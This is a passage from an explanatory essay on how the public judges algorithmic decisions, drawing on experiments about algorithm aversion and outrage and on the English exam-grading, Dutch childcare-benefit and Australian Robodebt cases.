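Politics can change how people weigh these things. Bansak and Paulson point out that Californians voted in 2020 against replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a campaign costing roughly $10 million portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. The experiment showed respondents all the figures side by side and left them to work out the racial gap themselves, whereas a campaign can focus on a single fault. When asked directly about their priorities in the bail scenario, 26% of respondents put fairness first, compared with 20% who chose avoiding wrongful detention.

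The average preference for humans also hides a split among respondents. In the bail contests, about 33% believed that real algorithms are both fairer than judges and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. About 40% believed the reverse and chose the human 63% of the time. Bansak and Paulson take this to mean that beliefs about performance drive most of the preference for humans. If they're right, some respondents didn't believe the figures they were shown, and what looks like dislike of machines is partly doubt about whether they work. But people who dislike the idea of a machine deciding bail may instead persuade themselves that it must be bad at it. The researchers did not vary these beliefs at random, so we can't tell from the data which comes first.

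Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, found more enthusiasm for algorithms on a closely related task. In experiments on predicting political events and whether criminals would reoffend, people trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice, even when they knew very little about the algorithm or were told that humans were just as good. The public worried little about several features of algorithms that concern scholars.

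The results probably differ because Kennedy and colleagues studied algorithms that gave advice, while Bansak and Paulson described an algorithm that decided who went to jail. People can want a judge to consider a risk score without wanting the score to replace the judge.

RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* also reports evidence against this view. Its survey experiment on employment and unemployment decisions found signs of an "algorithmic penalty", a tendency to judge algorithms more harshly than humans. The penalty therefore appears in decisions about bail, loans and jobs, though at least for bail and loans it is small enough for a plausible gain in performance to cancel it.

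### Who would decide instead

An algorithm always replaces somebody, and people don't see all officials as interchangeable. For *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey asked 970 Americans in October 2020 to imagine applying for welfare. They recruited the respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each respondent made three choices, each between two reviewers. The profiles described the reviewer's training and whether it was an official or an algorithm, and also gave the race and gender of officials.

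Respondents were 10.3 percentage points more likely to choose an official than an algorithm, but 29.8 points more likely to choose a reviewer with five or six years of training than one with less than a year. The larger effect of training fits the view that the public mainly wants competent decisions. Respondents also expected algorithms to be worse at applying equity.

Overall, Black respondents preferred officials to the algorithm by 16.6 points, and they preferred Black officials to others by over 10 points. When the official was of another race, they showed no clear preference between the official and the algorithm, although Gaozhao and colleagues had predicted they would prefer the algorithm. This comparison uses only part of a modest sample, so it is weak evidence that Black respondents were indifferent. It does suggest that an average preference for humans can depend heavily on which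 humans people have in mind.

The same may be true of political parties. *Ad Machina* reports an experiment from the summer of 2024 in which about 2,500 Americans said whether they would support AI setting the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Donald Trump had appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully tell respondents either that their own party's president had chosen Powell or that the other party's had. Support for handing the decision to AI was higher among respondents told that the other party's president had chosen him.

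The information raised support for AI by over 45% among people whose view of Powell it changed. That figure leaves out people who ignored the message or already knew it, so the effect on the whole public would be smaller. Central banking is also unusually technical, and people might feel differently about letting an AI decide who gets asylum. Even so, support for the same AI depended on who had appointed the official it would replace. If opinion works this way, support for an algorithm could shift from one party's supporters to the other's after an election, even if the software stayed the same.

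All these people were judging imaginary or distant decisions, but in the experiment in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), the decisions affected what participants took home. The researchers recruited 212 people, nearly all students, from the University of Hamburg's volunteer pool. Participants earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (a counting task) and talent (a short reasoning test). The researchers then paired them up, and each person chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens.

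The human decision-maker was another participant, who received a flat fee and was told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm copied the judgements of 506 people in the UK and Germany. For instance, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, about 76% of those people left the tokens as they were, so the algorithm did so with the same probability.

Participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. Fear of a biased human doesn't seem to explain this. In one version, everyone could see which of two paintings the others had preferred, a trivial detail psychologists use to make people favour their own group. This barely changed the share choosing the algorithm, from 63.3% to 63.9%.

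Yet once participants saw the results, they were slightly more satisfied with human decisions, even after the researchers accounted for what participants received. Their satisfaction depended mostly on their own gain or loss and on whether the outcome matched their idea of fairness. They reacted worst to decisions that followed no recognisable principle, such as equal shares or reward for effort. The algorithm made such decisions 13% of the time, compared with 3% for humans, because it drew its answer for each kind of token separately.

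Participants' satisfaction depended mainly on the decision itself, as the view predicts. But their choice of decision-maker beforehand poorly predicted whose decisions they would like afterwards. They were most annoyed when similar cases were treated differently, which this kind of software is prone to do, whereas an official who does so can at least be asked for a reason.

### From shoppers to claimants

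Very little of the evidence in the large reviews comes from government. According to the consumer review's data page, four of its 440 effect sizes come from public-sector research and another four from law, together less than 2%. Qin and colleagues list 83 articles, none later than 2022. Most are about advice, medicine, hiring, robots or news, and only a few concern the state, such as one on police decisions and one on citizens' views of AI in government.

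The general pattern also appears in government settings, where people's reactions depend on the task in Raviv's experiments, on performance in Bansak and Paulson's, and on the human alternative in the study of welfare reviewers. The average of −0.21 and the trend towards zero transfer much less well to these settings. Many of the consumer studies measure willingness to use a product, and a shopper who dislikes a chatbot can go to another shop, whereas a defendant cannot move their case to a court that still has a judge.

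People probably respond more negatively to an algorithm when they cannot leave. Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses in public safety than in business and management, though from few studies. Being unable to leave also makes errors more harmful. A wrong film recommendation wastes an evening, but a wrong fraud score can leave a family without money for rent. People can be relaxed about the film and furious about the fraud score without having any view about machines in general.

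MIT gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people tend to favour AI, since it involves searching more records than any person could read and doesn't seem to need a personal touch. A bank customer whose stolen card the software has just blocked will see it that way. But a parent whose childcare payments have stopped because the software flagged them will want someone to look at their particular case. Most members of the public who are asked about fraud detection imagine themselves as the customer.

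## The view that algorithms reduce public anger

On this view, people are less angry about a bad decision when an algorithm makes it, so an institution that uses one should face less backlash than an institution whose staff make the same mistakes. A parent whose childcare payments have stopped may be furious either way, but it is easier to suspect a caseworker of prejudice or spite than to suspect software of either. Psychologists have tested whether people get less angry when an algorithm does wrong. Legal scholars have a related worry, that officials will avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

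### Sexism by a program and by a person

Bigman and Gray found that people dislike letting machines make moral decisions, and they have also studied how people react when a machine makes a bad one. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of nearly 4,000 people, all completed before ChatGPT existed. The idea came from a recruiting program that Amazon scrapped after it turned out to penalise CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

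Most participants read about AeonTech, a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. The problem arose in the first stage of hiring, when each application was rated from one to five stars and only the best went to a committee. In the basic comparison, some participants read that a self-learning algorithm had systematically given women fewer stars, and the others read that a human resources specialist had done so.

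In the second study, 770 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discrimination. Their ratings averaged 73.4 for the specialist and 61.1 for the algorithm, a Cohen's d of 0.42. This gap, called the outrage deficit, also appeared in five more experiments on race, age and gender discrimination, with a d between 0.26 and 0.80. The smallest figure came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population, so it is probably the best guide to how the public would react.

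An effect of that size is easy to miss. In two of the eight studies, the first few hundred participants showed no significant gap in outrage, and the researchers recruited more. Adding participants when a result falls just short of significance raises the risk of a false positive, but the researchers publicly registered the change beforehand, and the results remained significant after a correction for repeated testing.

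Bigman and colleagues think algorithms provoke less outrage because people see them as less prejudiced. In the second study, participants rated how strongly they felt the decision-maker was sexist or disliked women, and the average was 74.7 for the specialist and 59.4 for the algorithm. The gap in outrage disappeared once the researchers accounted for these ratings, meaning that people who thought the algorithm was as prejudiced as the specialist were about as outraged by it.

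To test this more directly, the researchers ran a study of 783 North Americans and told some of them what kind of firm had written the program. Outrage averaged 5.85 out of 7 when a person had discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm had. It was 5.83 when the program came from a firm with a reputation for being hostile to women, and 4.96 when it came from a firm that women had founded and that paid both sexes equally. The algorithm therefore lowered outrage only when participants did not know of any sexist people behind it.

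The researchers acknowledge that those participants may simply have been angry at the sexist firm. In another test, they described the algorithm to some people as having humanlike tastes and opinions. These people thought it was more prejudiced than others did, but they were no more outraged, so perceived prejudice may not be the whole explanation.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) also found, across three studies with 1,153 participants, that people put a lot of blame on the developers and users of harmful AI systems. Participants blamed both groups more when the system gave an openly discriminatory reason for its decision, such as a person's race, but they blamed the system itself no more than before. An algorithm may therefore protect an agency from blame only until a journalist reveals that someone chose nationality as a risk factor.

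Better public understanding of AI would not necessarily make people angrier at algorithms. In Bigman and colleagues' study of 155 Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger outrage deficit. The sample was small, but the result is evidence against the idea that people are less angry at algorithms because they don't understand them.

### Anger at the company, legal liability and praise

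Protesters and voters can punish an institution, but they can't punish its software. The third study therefore matters most for backlash, because its 458 American participants rated their outrage at AeonTech itself. They did so once after learning how the company screened applications and again after learning that the screening had discriminated against women:

| Who screened the applications | Outrage before | Outrage after | Rise |
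|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |
| Algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |

Bigman and colleagues stress the last column, where discrimination by the algorithm caused a smaller rise in outrage. But participants had already disapproved of the company for letting software screen people, which cancelled out the smaller rise. The company with the algorithm ended up drawing more outrage, though the difference was not statistically significant. People can thus resent an algorithm's involvement, as the first view holds, and still be less provoked by its misconduct. The researchers suggest that asking the question twice may have anchored people to their first answer, so a single question might have given a different result.

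When the researchers asked about blame and punishment instead of outrage, they did find that using an algorithm gave a company some protection. Each of 211 participants compared a company that used an algorithm with one that used a specialist. Where both companies had discriminated against women, negative ratings averaged 54.4 for the company with the algorithm and 59.7 for the one with the specialist.

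Some participants read instead that both companies hired unusually many women. Their positive ratings averaged 41.9 for the company with the algorithm and 50.8 for the one with the specialist. People see less goodwill in a program, as well as less malice. Using the algorithm reduced praise by 9 points but blame by only 5, so on these figures an institution that expects its decisions to be good has more to lose than to gain in public opinion from using one.

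The protection was greatest in a study of legal liability. The researchers told 225 men in the US and Canada that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination under American civil rights law. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for holding the company liable averaged 66.6 when a specialist had discriminated and 49.1 when an algorithm had (d = 0.61). But the men had read that such a case requires proof of intentional prejudice. Those who doubted that software can intend anything may have been applying the law, and might still have found the company liable under a rule based only on results.

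Nearly all these participants were bystanders. In the large UK sample, men showed a clear outrage deficit over discrimination against women, while women showed a smaller one that narrowly missed statistical significance. *For Me or Against Me?* studied people who received the decisions themselves, and found that an unfavourable decision bothered them less when it came from AI because they thought AI was fairer. But those people had no evidence of discrimination. An applicant who learns from an audit that the software marked down thousands of women may well stop believing it is fair.

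### From anger to protest

Bigman and colleagues warn that less outrage could weaken collective action against discrimination. In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) tested this with 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States. Participants read an invented news report about AI systems discriminating against women, about human experts or officials doing so, or about an unrelated topic. They then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much the people or systems in the report could harm women, and how likely they themselves were to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment.

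People noticed discrimination about equally in the reports on AI and on human experts, but thought AI was less of a threat. In Türkiye, perceived threat averaged 5.56 after the report on human experts, 4.52 after the report on AI and 3.26 after an unrelated report. The American results followed the same order. Yet willingness to act did not differ significantly between the three groups in either country.

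This doesn't show that the calming effect of AI stops before protest, because reading about sexist humans didn't make people significantly more willing to act either, so there was no increase for AI to dampen. Willingness was already high, at 5.96 out of 7 among the Turkish women, perhaps because murders of women had been in the news shortly before. The questions also concerned equal treatment for women in general, and someone might sign a petition to scrap a particular hiring program without being any more willing than before to march for equality.

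### Officials who point at the software

The idea that officials can use algorithms as scapegoats comes largely from writing about judges. The legal scholar Harry Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the score that the judge ignored, so the judge is safer following the algorithm and citing its score afterwards. There is some evidence that real judges behave this way. The economist Alex Albright found that in Kentucky, a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient bail decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for a mistake if they followed the recommendation.

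That tells us what judges may expect, but the public may react differently. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested the public's reaction in 2021 on two representative samples of Americans, of 923 and 1,842 people. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents then rated how much they blamed the judge.

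Respondents blamed a judge who had advice from an algorithm more than a judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm and 6% when the judge rejected it. These effects are small, and they did not change how likely people were to vote for the judge. The source of the advice made no significant difference. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge.

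In March 2022, the researchers repeated the main comparisons with 1,423 people and found no significant differences in blame. There was some evidence that people who saw a judge follow the algorithm thought the judge should have relied more on their own judgement, and blamed the judge more for this reason. If that is right, judges who cite the algorithm to excuse a decision could draw more blame for it.

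*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) also found that respondents held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by humans. The survey experiment involved 2,483 people in the Netherlands, where a scandal over childcare benefits had brought down the government in 2021.

However, they assigned more responsibility to the organisation when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. So an agency may avoid some blame by buying its software. This might have little to do with algorithms, since political scientists have long argued that voters blame politicians less for a failed public service if a contractor runs it. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* reports support for this claim, from experiments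 with 3,600 people in places including Hong Kong and South Korea.

Two other experiments support the scapegoat claim. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI made or helped make the decision than when humans made it. They blamed the authorities more when they were also told how deserving the victims were. Newspapers covering a real scandal usually describe the victims, so using AI might protect the authorities less once the stories come out.

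The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) covers apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. Participants thought the decision-maker was less responsible if an AI system had contributed, but advice from another human reduced perceived responsibility by about as much.

### Why the results conflict

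| Experiment | Setting | What people rated | Effect of an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and colleagues, second study | US company, discrimination | Anger at the discrimination | Lower |
| Bigman and colleagues, third study | US company, discrimination | Anger at the company | No clear difference |
| MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy | Several fields, biased decision | Responsibility of the human decision-maker | Lower |
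| Tao and colleagues | Chinese government, error | Blame on the authorities | Lower |
| Ozer and colleagues | US court, mistaken release | Blame on the judge | Slightly higher or none |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Dutch public bodies, discrimination | Responsibility of the organisation | None |

Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for an algorithm's failures, but Dutch citizens did not. People might be stricter with governments than with companies because they can't avoid governments, but that can't explain the difference between the two countries.

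Separating discrimination from ordinary error doesn't help much either. If algorithms reduce anger because people see no prejudice in them, they should do little to reduce anger after a simple mistake, since few people blame such mistakes on prejudice anyway. The results for American judges fit this prediction, but those for Chinese authorities do not. Chinese respondents may have been lenient for another reason, such as thinking that officials couldn't have foreseen or controlled the error.

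National differences may therefore matter. The Dutch had just lived through a scandal that taught them to look for the officials behind a system. Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the authorities, but this should have lowered blame for human errors too, so it can't explain the gap by itself. There is only one experiment of this kind in each country, and each used a different story, so nobody can tell how much of the conflict between the results is due to nationality.

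The distinction between anger and responsibility explains more. Anger depends heavily on motive, whereas people can hold an institution responsible just because it was in charge. A landlord who forgets to service a boiler is responsible for the leak, but tenants would be much angrier if the landlord had sabotaged it. This would explain why Americans were less outraged by a sexist program while the Dutch held public bodies just as responsible for one. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, describes a similar pattern in customer service, where people hold a robot less responsible for a mistake than they would a human employee, but hold the company more responsible. The distinction doesn't explain the Chinese and MIT results, in which an algorithm reduced blame or responsibility.

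The MIT study and Ozer and colleagues' study differ on whether taking advice helps or hurts the person who decides, but both found that people treat advice from an algorithm much like advice from a human. So even if a judge can deflect blame by citing a risk score, citing a probation officer's report would probably work as well.

How researchers ask about blame can also affect the answer. Ozer and colleagues let people blame the judge and the algorithm separately, so blaming one need not reduce blame for the other. Jurors, by contrast, divide a fixed total of damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors could first assign some of the fault to an AI system, and then had to divide the fault again without it. In the paper, "blame leakage" means that some of the AI's share goes to someone other than the company that deployed the system,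 such as the victim.

Blame may also shift to someone lower down. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes the legal scholar John Danaher's argument that people want to punish somebody for a harm even when a machine caused it and no human deserves the punishment. Danaher expects this to lead to scapegoating. *Hiding Behind Machines* warns that human operators might become the scapegoats for technical failures. In a welfare office, the caseworker who clicked "approve" could be blamed instead of the minister who bought the system.

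### An experiment that could settle it

In the studies by Bigman and colleagues and by Ozer and colleagues, participants learned that an algorithm was involved, but nobody in the stories used it as an excuse. Scapegoating requires an official to blame the algorithm, as personnel at Stanford did, and the public may recognize this as an excuse. Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues, in *When blame avoidance backfires*, studied the scapegoating of an outgroup during the Covid-19 pandemic, and warn that divisive attempts to avoid blame may alienate even supporters. Blaming a computer is less divisive than blaming a group of people, so it might not backfire in the same way.

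A decisive experiment would randomly assign participants to read one of 16 versions of a story, which would differ in four details: whether an official or an algorithm made the decision, whether the institution was a company or a government agency, whether the decision was discriminatory or an ordinary error, and whether the head of the institution accepted responsibility or blamed whichever had made the decision. Because the head would blame a junior official in some versions and an algorithm in others, researchers could test whether software makes a better scapegoat than a subordinate.

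They would need to run the same experiment in at least China, the Netherlands and the United States. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, say, an algorithm protects companies more than agencies by a d of 0.2, they would need about 3,100 people in each country. No experiment described here had that many participants, which may be why nobody yet knows which of these details matters.

Participants would separately rate their anger at the decision and the institution's responsibility for it, then choose whether to give part of their payment to a group campaigning against such decisions. If people were less angry at the algorithm but gave just as much, the outrage deficit would do little to protect institutions from a backlash. If they also gave less, and gave least when the head of the institution blamed the software, officials would have good reason to keep blaming it.

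## Exam grades, child benefits and welfare debts in three countries

In England, the Netherlands and Australia, government systems that relied on algorithms harmed large numbers of people, and all three governments eventually backed down. People still disagree about whether the public objected to the algorithms or to harsh policies that algorithms happened to carry out. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, blamed the exam results on a "mutant algorithm", as Camden recalled in *Ofqual fundamental mistake to believe algorithm grades would ever be acceptable*. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a book chapter on Australian social services, points out that computers had helped run the country's benefits system for decades, and blames the welfare debt scandal on bad governance, bad design and disregard for the law.

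An algorithm can also cause harm without being what people are angry about. Software may let a welfare agency pursue 400,000 people it could never afford to pursue by hand, yet the victims may still direct all their anger at the minister. The algorithm's contribution to the harm may therefore differ from its contribution to the anger.

### A grade for an exam nobody sat

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of Covid-19. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had wanted to hold them with social distancing, or else delay them, and offered calculated grades only as a third option. The Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, chose calculated grades and wanted the overall results to resemble those of earlier years. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, gave MPs this account at a hearing in September, published as the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19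 on education and children's services* (2020).

In each subject, teachers estimated the grade each student would have got and ranked all the students their school had entered. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because people are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades. Almost all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. In A levels, the exams that 18-year-olds take to get into university, the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%.

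In most cases Ofqual therefore set aside the teachers' grades and kept only their rankings. The method, with a worked example of one school, appears in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). It used no machine learning. For each school, subject and grade, a formula predicted the share of students who would get that grade or better:

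predicted share = past share + match rate × (share expected this year − share expected in past years)

The past share is the proportion of the school's students who got a given grade in that subject over the previous three years. The expected shares come from a national table showing how students with similar GCSE results (the exams at 16) usually did at A level. The match rate shrinks the adjustment when the exam boards could not find GCSE results for some students.

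In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of the school's past students had got a B or better. Based on GCSE results, the national table implied a share of 38.3% for those students and 43.7% for the 35 students in the 2020 class. The match rate was 0.89, so the predicted share for the 2020 class was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%, or about 17 students.

The first 17 students in the teachers' ranking then got a B or better. The 18th got a C, even if the teachers had predicted a B. The formula also predicted that 3.1% of the 35 students, or one person, would fail, so the student ranked last failed. The exam boards then adjusted the grade boundaries to fit a national prediction, which could change the grades of students close to a boundary, but nobody looked at any student's work.

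Predictions for a handful of students are unreliable, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight where a school had fewer than about 15 entries in a subject, and used them unchanged for the smallest groups. In Latin, 72% of schools had groups small enough to keep the teachers' grades, compared with 9% in maths. The share of Latin grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points above Ofqual's national prediction, while the gap in maths was 0.4 points.

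### Who lost

The formula lowered about 280,000 (39.1%) of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted and raised 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more.

Strong students at schools with weak records were most at risk of being marked down. If nobody at a school had got an A* in physics for three years, the formula could award one only if the new class had better GCSE results than earlier classes, however good its best student was. Ofqual knew about this problem and expected appeals to deal with the affected cases, which an MP at the hearing said it had put at about 0.2% of young people. Robert Halfon, the Conservative chair of the Education Committee, said the regulator had seen the problem, found no solution and "chose to carry on", according to The Independent's *Ofqual ‘chose to carry on’ despite concerns over exam results algorithm*.

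Whether the formula hurt poorer students depends on what their grades are compared with. The share of grades at C or above was 10.4 percentage points lower than teachers had predicted for students from poorer backgrounds, and 8.3 points lower for better-off students. Ofqual replied that the gaps between groups in the final grades were similar to those in earlier years. Taylor conceded that the rule for small classes had favoured private schools, but told MPs that the teachers' grades would have favoured them more. Both sides may have had their facts right, because teachers had been especially generous to poorer students, so a formula that removed this generosity lowered their grades more.

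As a group, the students did better than those of 2019, and the share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points. But students compared their results with their teachers' predictions, and four in ten grades were lower than predicted. Taylor gave MPs an example. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them have a bad day and get a B, and they know why. The formula had to give 200 students a B without any of them having had a bad day. All 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students, so even a perfectly calibrated formula would have left 200 people feeling cheated.

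### Four days in August

The day before the A-level results, Halfon warned in *The unconscious bias of standardised grades* (2020) that only a quarter of school staff expected all students to get a fair deal. Scotland had already dropped a similar system on 11 August, a week after its own results. Williamson responded by promising that students in England could appeal using their mock exam marks, although Ofqual doubted that these could produce valid grades.

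Students got their results on Thursday 13 August. On Saturday afternoon, Ofqual published rules for mock-exam appeals that it had agreed with Williamson's department. That evening Williamson phoned to say that the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met that night, and Ofqual took the rules down. By then the board thought that appeals would give 85–90% of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, while a few would miss out because they had no mock result. On Sunday evening it decided to use the teachers' grades for everyone, and the government announced the reversal on Monday 17 August. Students kept whichever grade was higher, the teachers' or the formula's.

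Most of the people who forced this were 18-year-olds. The Hertie School, a German public policy university, credits the London student Curtis Parfitt Ford with a petition against the grading system. That Sunday, students chanted obscenities about the algorithm outside the Department for Education.

Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned on 25 August, but Williamson kept his job for another 13 months. The Conservatives gained council seats in England's local elections in May 2021, and the Scottish National Party, which had run the Scottish system, won that month's election to the Scottish Parliament. The Conservatives lost about two thirds of their seats at the next British general election, in July 2024. By then they had been through three prime ministers and a surge in inflation, so the result is almost no evidence of how the exam grades affected voters.

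### What the students objected to

The chants and the demand for teachers' grades fit the view that people resent being judged by machines. But the teachers' grades were also higher, so the protesters may have wanted better grades. To separate the two explanations, we would need a case in which human judgement lowered the grades.

What happened next comes close. In 2021 teachers set the grades without a formula, and 44.8% of A-level entries across the UK got an A or A*, compared with 25.4% in 2019. Exams then returned, and Ofqual had the exam boards bring grades back down. The share fell to 36.4% in 2022 and 27.2% in 2023. Students in 2023 got far fewer top grades than students two years older because of the regulator's decision, and the government never had to reverse that decision.

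Neither a harsh result nor the use of statistics was therefore enough to start a revolt. Exam boards also use statistical predictions to set grade boundaries in ordinary years, according to Ofqual, and few students mind. In 2023 grades depended on an exam the candidates had sat, whereas in 2020 they depended on a teacher's ranking and the results of earlier students at the same school. Qin and colleagues' framework would predict the complaint that the 2020 decision ignored the individual. A panel of officials who assigned grades from a school's past results might have provoked the same anger, although nobody has tried it.

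Some evidence supports the view that algorithms shield the people in charge. Johnson could blame the software, and Williamson kept his job. But in the Commons debate on 9 September, which Streetguide's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020) reproduces, Labour attacked a "flawed algorithm" and in the same sentence accused Williamson of having pushed for it. Collier's resignation may have protected Williamson more than the software did.

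### A Dutch benefits law with no sense of proportion

Dutch parents who use childcare can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks claims afterwards. Under the law, parents had to repay the whole benefit over a small fault. At the same time, a risk score picked out families by nationality, and officials treated parents as fraudsters.

The financial damage came from the law, which the tax authority and the highest administrative court read as all or nothing. A parent who could not account for part of the cost lost the whole year's benefit, and this rule could be applied without a computer. Suppose a family's childcare costs €13,000, of which the state pays €12,000, and the parents can prove that they paid €800 of their €1,000 share. The tax authority would reclaim about €185 under a proportional rule, but under the all-or-nothing rule it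 reclaimed the full €12,000. The court did not abandon this reading until October 2019.

The tax authority used a learning algorithm to flag high-risk applications, with nationality as one factor (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*). Tax employees then checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask for more documents. The country's data protection authority found discrimination both in the automated selection and in the officials' own investigations. The families harmed were largely of Moroccan, Turkish and Dutch Antillean origin.

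Officials also chose targets without using the score. In 2014 fraud investigators became suspicious of a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the tax authority stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it. Officials lost or ignored documents that parents sent in, and refused payment plans to people they had labelled deliberate offenders. In 2017 one of the tax authority's legal advisers wrote that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but managers did not act on the advice. Families across the country had to repay up to tens of thousands of euros, and some went bankrupt or broke up.

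Removing the score would have spared some families, especially those officials would never have noticed without it. But if the law had been proportionate, the families flagged for checks would have faced small corrections instead of ruin.

### From a closed file to a fallen government

The public took years to get angry. The national ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case in 2017, three years after the payments stopped. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, kept pressing their cases in court. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL began to expose the wider pattern in 2018, and two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, who belonged to one of the governing parties, kept asking questions.

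The junior finance minister responsible resigned in December 2019. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the whole government resigned on 15 January 2021. There had been no mass uprising of claimants. The victims were scattered and often poor, and many assumed they had made a mistake on a form.

Voters did not punish the government in the March 2021 election, two months later. The four governing parties went from 76 to 78 of the 150 seats in the lower house, and in January 2022 they formed the next government with the same prime minister, Mark Rutte. The pandemic dominated the campaign, which may have helped them. The scandal may have hurt them later. Omtzigt, whom it had made famous, founded a new party that won 20 seats in November 2023, when the four parties fell to 41 in total. But the government had just collapsed over asylum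 policy, and Omtzigt campaigned on much more than benefits.

Of the three cases, the Dutch one best supports the view that people object to bad decisions, whoever makes them. Much of the harm came from a legal rule and from human conduct, and people directed their anger at ministers and the tax authority. The risk score contributed to the anger mainly because it used nationality, and officials were discriminating too. Bigman and colleagues found that people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible, largely because they see less prejudice in an algorithm than in a person. But the Dutch knew about prejudice in both the risk score and the officials' conduct, so the use of an algorithm did little to reduce their outrage.

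### What the scandal taught civil servants

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc were preparing an experiment on Dutch civil servants when the scandal peaked. They ran it from 2 to 22 February 2021, weeks after the government resigned. A government research panel invited 3,294 civil servants, and 1,345 took part.

Each participant had to choose which of three teachers would not have their contract renewed. Every teacher had a written evaluation and a score predicting their performance, and the teacher with the lowest score had the best evaluation. Half the participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and half that human experts had. The researchers counted how many participants followed the scores and chose the lowest-scoring teacher.

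Only 4.8% did so when the score came from an algorithm, compared with 8.6% when it came from experts. In two earlier experiments with a total of 1,509 Dutch citizens, the figures were 11.1% for the algorithm and 10.5% for experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third of the civil servants mentioned the benefits scandal when asked for an example of a public body that used an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller, at 6.9% compared with 8.8%, and not statistically significant.

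Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal made officials warier of algorithms. If they're right, scandals produced some of the distrust that researchers measure, so that distrust can't have caused them. Their evidence is only suggestive. Nobody had surveyed civil servants before the scandal, and the comparison is with ordinary citizens, who may always have treated such scores differently. The group of 498 was also too small to rule out a real gap.

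The civil servants also reacted to ethnicity. One teacher in the scenario had either a Dutch or a Moroccan-sounding name. Participants were less likely to follow a low score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0%) than against the Dutch one (8.3%), whether the score came from an algorithm or from experts. Citizens in the earlier experiment were more likely to follow it against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (12.3%) than against the Dutch one (8.6%). The scandal therefore seems to have taught officials to watch for ethnic discrimination from any source, though some may only have wanted to look fair, since the panel had links to the government.

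### Robodebt's arithmetic

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments dating back as far as 2010. It compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with tax office records. People reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year, so the scheme divided the year's income evenly across 26 fortnights.

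Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims unemployment benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The real rules were more complicated but worked similarly.

The tax record shows 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each. The scheme therefore treats the person as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit and hidden it:

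- benefit lost each fortnight: 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450
- debt over 13 fortnights: 13 × 450 = A$5,850

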